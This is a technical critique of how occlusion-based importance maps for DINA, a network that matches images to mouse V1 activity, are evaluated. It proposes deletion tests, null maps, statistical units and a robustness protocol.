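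The right unit of analysis depends on the claim. For a claim about how one trained network treats photographs, the unit is the image, so one should average the blobs within each image before comparing images. For a claim about mouse V1, the unit is the mouse, and there are only four. By a standard formula, m blobs from the same mouse with a correlation of ρ carry as much information as m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With about 1,740 blobs per mouse and a correlation of only 0.05, the 7,000 blobs carry as much information as about 80 independent ones. More images would hardly help, because the total for four mice cannot exceed 4/ρ, which is also 80.

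Having only four mice also limits the statistical tests. If blobs scored higher than their control windows in all four, a two-sided sign test, which counts only the direction of each difference, would give a p-value of 0.125. With ten mice, the same agreement would give 0.002. Bolaños and colleagues averaged over several hundred neurons in each mouse before comparing V1 with LM across ten mice. This approach is a good model for an analysis of blobs. A later test of theirs was less strict. It compared distances between pairs of texture families and counted six pairs from each of ten mice as 60 observations, but pairs from the same mouse aren't independent because they share neurons and texture families.

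Because each mouse has its own model, a difference between two mice could come from their brains, the quality of the recordings, or the random starting weights of the two networks. Training several models on the same mouse would show how much the scores vary because of the starting weights alone. Another approach is to use one model for all animals. *Multi-Modal Latent Variables for Cross-Individual Primary Visual Cortex Modeling and Analysis* describes a system that maps pictures and V1 activity into a shared space without fine-tuning for each animal, and then traces the shared variables back to the original data. Comparing mice within such a system would avoid differences between separately trained networks.

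## Testing whether the regions matter to the network

Each value in an importance map comes from hiding small parts of a picture one at a time. Wang and colleagues conclude more broadly from their blobs that a few separate places together drive DINA's feature map. Testing this requires hiding or keeping all of a picture's blobs at once, then comparing the result with those for other regions and other networks.

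### Deleting the blobs

For each picture, the deletion test has four steps:

1. Hide all the blobs together under a soft-edged mask and measure the feature change.
2. Move the blobs' outlines to random places elsewhere in the picture. Keep the new arrangement only if hiding it changes the pixels about as much in total as hiding the blobs did.
3. Hide the regions in the new arrangement and measure the feature change again.
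4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 99 arrangements, and count how many change the features at least as much as the blobs did.

If three of the 99 do, the p-value for that picture is (3 + 1) / (99 + 1), or 0.04.

The random regions used for comparison should match the blobs in contrast as well as area, because local-mean fill alters high-contrast regions more and DINA's blobs tend to lie in such regions. Suppose hiding the blobs changes the features by 0.12, hiding random regions of equal area changes them by 0.04, and hiding random regions that also match the blobs' contrast changes them by 0.11. Contrast then explains nearly all of the apparent threefold difference in importance. Some pictures have too little contrast outside their blobs for a match, and a study should report how many it left out for this reason.

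Blobs that pass this test matter more to the network than comparable regions of the same size. DINA's blobs cover only 5% of the picture, so the rest could still matter more in total.

### Keeping only the blobs

The preservation test replaces everything outside the blobs and measures how much of the original feature map survives. Even a blank picture produces a feature map with some similarity to the original, so the score needs a baseline:

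P = (S_blobs − S_blank) / (1 − S_blank)

S_blobs is the similarity to the original map when only the blobs are visible, and S_blank is the similarity when the fill covers the whole picture. If these are 0.44 and 0.30, P is 0.20, so the blobs preserve a fifth of the similarity that the complete picture adds over the blank one. The comparison is again with random regions of matched area and contrast.

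If the feature map depends mainly on a few places, P should be high. If the network uses the whole image and the blobs are only slightly more important than the rest, the blobs could pass the deletion test and still have a low P.

Wang and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the neural tower by rebuilding the neural feature map from only the most responsive neurons. On average, the top 12% were enough to reach an SSIM of 0.9 with the full map, while random subsets had to be much larger. This result partly reflects the tower's design, which multiplies each neuron's vector by that neuron's response, so weak responses add little to the input. Still, the random subsets were a sensible control, and Wang and colleagues describe no equivalent for image regions.

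The image version replaces about 95% of the picture, so missingness bias could lower P even if the blobs contain everything the network normally uses. The deletion test largely avoids this problem.

### Null maps

A null map shows what the procedure produces when the network has learned nothing. To make one for DINA, a researcher gives the image tower random weights and leaves the pictures, window, rescaling and threshold unchanged. The researcher needs several sets of random weights because any one set could be unusual.

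If untrained towers also produce about six blobs of 150 pixels, those figures come from the method, the architecture and the photographs. If untrained towers produce 15 blobs and the trained tower produces six, training has probably concentrated the importance.

One can also correlate the trained and untrained networks' maps of the same picture. Smooth maps correlate somewhat by chance. For two unrelated maps of A pixels with a point spread of s, the standard deviation of the correlation is about √(2πs²/A), which for DINA is √(151/18,360), or 0.09. A correlation of 0.15 for one picture therefore means little, but an average of 0.15 over 280 pictures would be hard to attribute to chance. Random kernels respond to contrast, so a high correlation would mean that the trained network's map gives little evidence that training made the places it marks important, though the network could still use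 them.

Huber and colleagues randomised their networks one layer at a time, starting from the output. This also shows which layers a map depends on.

A second kind of null map tests the claim about V1 more directly. The researcher assigns each neural response to the wrong picture and trains DINA on the mismatched pairs. The training method and pictures stay the same, but the responses no longer carry information about the pictures they are paired with. If the blobs have the same number, size and content after this training, those statistics are not evidence about V1. Sarpong and Commey consider both randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient, since a map can depend on the weights and still be wrong.

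A positive control would show whether the procedure finds regions that do matter. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) provides synthetic pictures of birds from which individual parts, such as a beak or a wing, can be removed. One can then compare a map with the effect of removing a part, without having to replace the part with an arbitrary fill.

### Scoring an occlusion map with more occlusion

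The deletion test is partly circular if it uses the same occluder as the map. Suppose the image tower responds strongly to any smooth spot surrounded by texture. DINA's occluder creates such spots in textured areas, so the map has high values there. Hiding these areas again with the same fill recreates the spots and changes the features, which seems to confirm the map. Huber and colleagues used no deletion test because they considered it too similar to the way occlusion maps are made.

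Even for a linear model, the result of a deletion test can depend on how the test changes the pixels. Let f = x₁ + 3x₂, with x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 2. Replacing the first pixel with zero lowers f by 10, and replacing the second lowers it by 6, so an occlusion map that fills with zeros ranks the first pixel higher. The gradients are 1 and 3, so a gradient map ranks the second higher. If the deletion test also fills with zeros, the occlusion map scores better. If the test instead adds the same amount of noise to either pixel, f changes three times as much for the second pixel, and the gradient map scores better.

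Picard and colleagues prove that, for linear models in general, occlusion and RISE are among the methods with the best possible deletion score when removed pixels are set to zero, while plain and smoothed gradients score best when the pixels are replaced with noise. The methods that score best are those whose definition of removal matches the test's.

A test is more independent if its fill and measure differ from those used to make the map. For example, if a map was made with local-mean fill and SSIM, a deletion test could use grey fill and measure how often the neural response still retrieves the correct picture. Another advantage of this measure is that it uses the recorded neurons.

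### How the fill changes benchmark rankings

Studies that compare mapping methods usually remove pixels in order of importance (deletion) or restore them in that order (insertion). Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 methods on over 2,000 ImageNet pictures, using 11 different fills for the removed pixels. The ranking of methods by deletion score changed greatly with the fill, so a researcher could choose a fill that favours a particular method.

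The insertion ranking was more stable, but about 80% of the insertion score came from steps at which the picture was still very unlike an ordinary one to the network. Picard and colleagues suggest that insertion scores are highest for the method that makes the picture look normal again soonest. If so, the ranking may not show which map best describes how the network processes ordinary pictures.

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, propose removing pixels twice, once with the most important first and once with the least important first, and subtracting the results. Suppose a mild fill gives average class scores of 0.30 and 0.60 for the two orders, and a harsher fill gives 0.10 and 0.40. The gap is 0.30 both times because the general damage from the fill cancels out. Blücher and colleagues report consistent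 rankings across 40 ways of removing pixels. Picard and colleagues found that some inconsistency remained when they tested more mapping methods and other fills.

Work from October 2026 still takes this precaution. *READ* (2026), a study of maps for video, subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score and removes regions in two ways. It notes that deleting the least relevant regions first leaves the same regions visible as insertion does, so the difference is essentially Blücher and colleagues' measure. As controls, it scores a random map and a map that favours the centre. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses the same difference and repeats its evaluation with two fills because the results are sensitive to the choice of fill.

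Another approach is ROAR (remove and retrain), which Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019. Researchers remove the highest-ranked pixels from every picture, train a new network on the altered pictures, and measure how much accuracy falls. Because the new network has learned from such pictures, their unnatural look can't explain the drop in accuracy. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) objects that the replacement values can still bias the result if they differ from those the mapping method assumed, and that retraining takes a lot of computation. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* also reports that existing tests give conflicting rankings and require a prohibitive amount of computation.

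For DINA, retraining would first require maps for all 2,800 pictures, which would take 12.9 million network runs per mouse without repeats. The new towers might then use the same information from outside the blobs. A small loss of accuracy would show that the blobs aren't necessary for matching pictures to neural activity, but the original network could still have relied on them.

### Maps of Atari agents

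The benchmark by Huber and colleagues shows how much the fill can matter, even with carefully tuned maps. They trained networks to play four Atari games and compared five ways of making maps, after trying 4,918 combinations of settings. They ran the insertion test on 1,000 frames of each game, uncovering 84 pixels at a time, and recorded each network's estimate of the future score, scaled so that its estimate for the complete frame is 1.

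The occlusion maps in the table used black patches. The columns give the average area under the insertion curve when the covered frame was black and when it was random pixels.

| Game | Occlusion map, black | Random map, black | Occlusion map, random pixels | Random map, random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 3.08 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| Breakout | 3.16 | 2.13 | −0.72 | −2.21 |
| Frostbite | 5.65 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
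| Space Invaders | 1.01 | 0.56 | −0.70 | −1.10 |

When the occluder and the test both used black, the occlusion maps beat random maps in every game. When the test used random pixels instead, they did worse than random maps in Pac-Man and Frostbite. Changing the occluder to grey reversed the pattern. The Pac-Man score with random pixels rose to 2.98, and performance on black frames fell to about the level of random maps.

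The results varied a lot between frames, with a standard deviation of 3.2 for the Pac-Man score of 3.08. Scores far above 1 are also odd, because they mean the network often predicted more points from a partly covered frame than from the complete one. The test therefore measures, at least in part, how the network responds to unusual frames. Huber and colleagues conclude that researchers must decide which kind of disturbance is meaningful for their purpose.

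### Equally accurate networks with different maps

Even a map that passes every test describes only one network. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks of Image Authenticity Judgments* (April 2026), Re Depaolini and Hasson examined whether networks that predict the same human judgments also produce similar maps. They used 1,367 AI-generated pictures that 25 people had rated for how real they looked. They took six pretrained networks, kept their weights fixed, and trained a small network on top of each to predict the average rating. They trained each small network ten times, with different starting weights and data splits.

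The two best models, Barlow Twins and DenseNet-161, had correlations of 0.62 and 0.63 with the ratings, about 80% of the highest value that the noise in the data allows. Re Depaolini and Hasson made maps with Grad-CAM, LIME and occlusion. For the occlusion maps, they centred squares 3, 17 and 65 pixels wide on every pixel and averaged the changes in the predicted rating.

Grad-CAM maps from different training runs of the same architecture had average correlations of 0.78 to 0.99. Maps from different architectures agreed much less. Their occlusion maps had average correlations near zero, except for those of the two closely related VGG networks, which had an average of 0.35. Agreement was also low for LIME, and low to moderate for Grad-CAM.

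The VGG networks had also learned something different from the other four, although their prediction accuracy did not show it. People's ratings of authenticity and image quality had a correlation of 0.84, so a network could predict authenticity by measuring quality. After Re Depaolini and Hasson removed the part of the ratings that quality explained, the VGG networks' predictions had almost no correlation with authenticity (0.01 and 0.03), compared with 0.15 to 0.24 for the other networks.

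The near-zero agreement may overstate how differently the networks use a picture. Pixel-by-pixel correlations are low when two detailed maps highlight slightly different parts of the same object, and the networks may also respond differently to blank squares. For some pictures, the occlusion maps of different networks had correlations above 0.5. The high agreement within architectures is also less impressive than it looks, because only the small added network changed between runs. Re Depaolini and Hasson list as a limitation that they did not check the maps by randomising the weights.

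They conclude that maps from successful models are currently weak evidence about how people make such judgments. The maps are also weak evidence about brains, because a network can predict neural activity without using the same parts of the picture in the same way as the brain. If several accurate networks with different architectures agreed, a shared explanation would be more plausible, though the networks could all share a bias.

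DINA's results include a suitable second network, the VGG-16 baseline. DINA ranks the correct picture first more often than the baseline for all four mice, but the correct picture is in the top ten about as often with the baseline (67.5%) as with DINA (68.8%). The baseline does better on the top-ten measure for three of the four mice, though one of those results is uncertain because DINA's top-five and top-ten figures for that mouse are identical. The baseline's feature maps look like noise, so two networks can evidently identify a similar number of pictures with very different feature maps. Running the occlusion analysis on both would show whether the blobs differ too.

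### From DINA's image tower to V1

Wang and colleagues infer from the blobs that V1 encodes pictures through parallel, local features rather than long-range spatial integration. But the occlusion analysis tested only the image tower, and a region that matters to one tower may not matter to the other.

The blobs also don't show whether a network processes parts of a picture in parallel or integrates them. Let a and b be the values from two distant parts, both equal to 1, and suppose that hiding a part sets its value to 0. A network that computes a + b processes the parts in parallel, while one that computes a × b integrates them. Hiding either part lowers the output by 1 in both networks, so both give a map with two separate blobs. A small occluder tends to produce small regions regardless of how the network combines the parts.

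Hiding pairs of blobs would distinguish the two networks. Let h be the original feature map, h_A and h_B the maps with one blob hidden, and h_AB the map with both hidden. The interaction is

h − h_A − h_B + h_AB

which is zero if the two blobs contribute separately. For a + b it is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, and for a × b it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. A picture with six blobs has 15 pairs and needs only 22 network runs. Most deep networks will show some interaction, so the useful comparison is with pairs of matched random regions.

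Another test could use the existing runs to measure, for each occluder position, what share of the total change in the feature map falls in the cells beneath the window. A DINA window covers about 35 of the 1,024 cells, so the share would be about 3% if the change spread evenly over the map, and near 100% if processing were local. DINA's analysis discards this information by averaging SSIM over all the cells.

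Wang and Lu used a similar measure of locality in image classifiers. They compared the internal features of pictures with and without a visual cue, such as a background, and found that the difference spread beyond the cue's location in later layers. In 80 to 89% of cases, replacing the features at the original location could still undo much of the cue's effect on the prediction after the difference had spread. A local region can thus have a strong effect even when its influence has spread through the network.

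Wang and colleagues' own masking test is also hard to reconcile with their claim that the feature map arises without long-range integration. The global stream, which connects all locations, preserved the map much better than the local stream did. This doesn't prove that the map involves such integration, because the global stream also works at a lower resolution and may just carry the coarse structure that the match depends on.

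The other evidence cited supports part of the conclusion. Physiologists have long known that V1 neurons have small receptive fields, so parallel local features reasonably describe much of what V1 does. The neuron test and the highly uneven attention weights between neurons suggest that relatively few neurons and connections dominate the neural tower's map. Neither result shows which parts of a picture those neurons respond to, or rules out interactions between distant parts.

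A direct test would be to show mice the original pictures, copies with the blobs hidden, and copies with matched random regions hidden. If V1 responses depend on the blobs, hiding them should change the responses more than hiding the random regions does. Hiding pairs of blobs would test for long-range interactions in the neurons themselves.

### A robustness protocol

Before such an experiment, a researcher can check whether the blobs stay similar under reasonable changes to the method. For DINA, the check could use three window widths (σ = 2, 4 and 8), two fills (the local mean and a fixed grey), and two measures of feature change (1 − SSIM and cosine distance), which gives 12 maps per picture. Thresholding each map at 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 then gives 60 sets of blobs.

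Only changing the width or fill requires new network runs, because both measures use the same feature maps. At a stride of 2, each picture needs 6 × 4,590 = 27,540 runs, 20% more than the 22,950 that Wang and colleagues used for five repeats with identical settings.

The next table shows how much the blob count can vary for one idealised picture in which the network depends on four points. Two of the points have a peak height of 1 and lie 12 pixels apart. The other two are isolated and have peak heights of 0.78 and 0.56. The counts follow from the point spread for a squared measure.

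| Window width σ | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Wider windows merge the close pair into a single higher peak, so the isolated points fall below the threshold after rescaling. The number of regions drops from four to one, although the network and the image stay the same.

A constant count across all 60 settings is therefore too much to ask. A better criterion is whether the trained network differs from the null maps in the same direction at most settings. The full procedure is:

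1. Write down the claim before making the maps, such as "the trained tower has fewer blobs than untrained ones", and decide how many settings must support it.
2. Make the 12 maps for each picture, and record the raw range of feature changes before rescaling.
3. Count and measure the blobs at all five thresholds.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with untrained towers and, if possible, with towers trained on mismatched pairs.
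5. Check whether peaks stay in about the same place across maps. Comparing outlines would be misleading, because blobs grow with the window.
6. Run the deletion and preservation tests with the fill that the map did not use.
7. Average within each picture and then within each mouse, and report the four mice separately.

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey published a ten-item reporting checklist, which they describe as a proposal rather than an established standard. They recommend at least one randomisation test, one measure of faithfulness and one of stability. They wrote the checklist for methods that divide a prediction among its inputs, so some items need adapting for distances between feature maps. The table applies the checklist to DINA.

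| Checklist item | What Wang and colleagues specify | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Model and output | Image tower, SSIM of its feature map | SSIM constants |
| Features and display | Rescaling, threshold of 0.6 | Neighbour rule, minimum blob size, raw range |
| Reference | Local mean | Results with grey fill |
| Perturbation | One Gaussian window, σ = 4, α = 1 | Results at σ = 2 and 8 |
| Sampling | Stride of 2 | Grid position, treatment of borders |
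| Mathematical properties | None | Values have no sign and don't add up to a total |
| Approximation and randomness | Five repeats | Source of any randomness, variation between training runs |
| Sanity checks | None for the importance maps | Null maps |
| Faithfulness and stability | None for the blobs | Deletion and preservation tests, counts at all settings |
| Known failures | Artificial edges | Contrast bias, merged peaks, interactions between regions |
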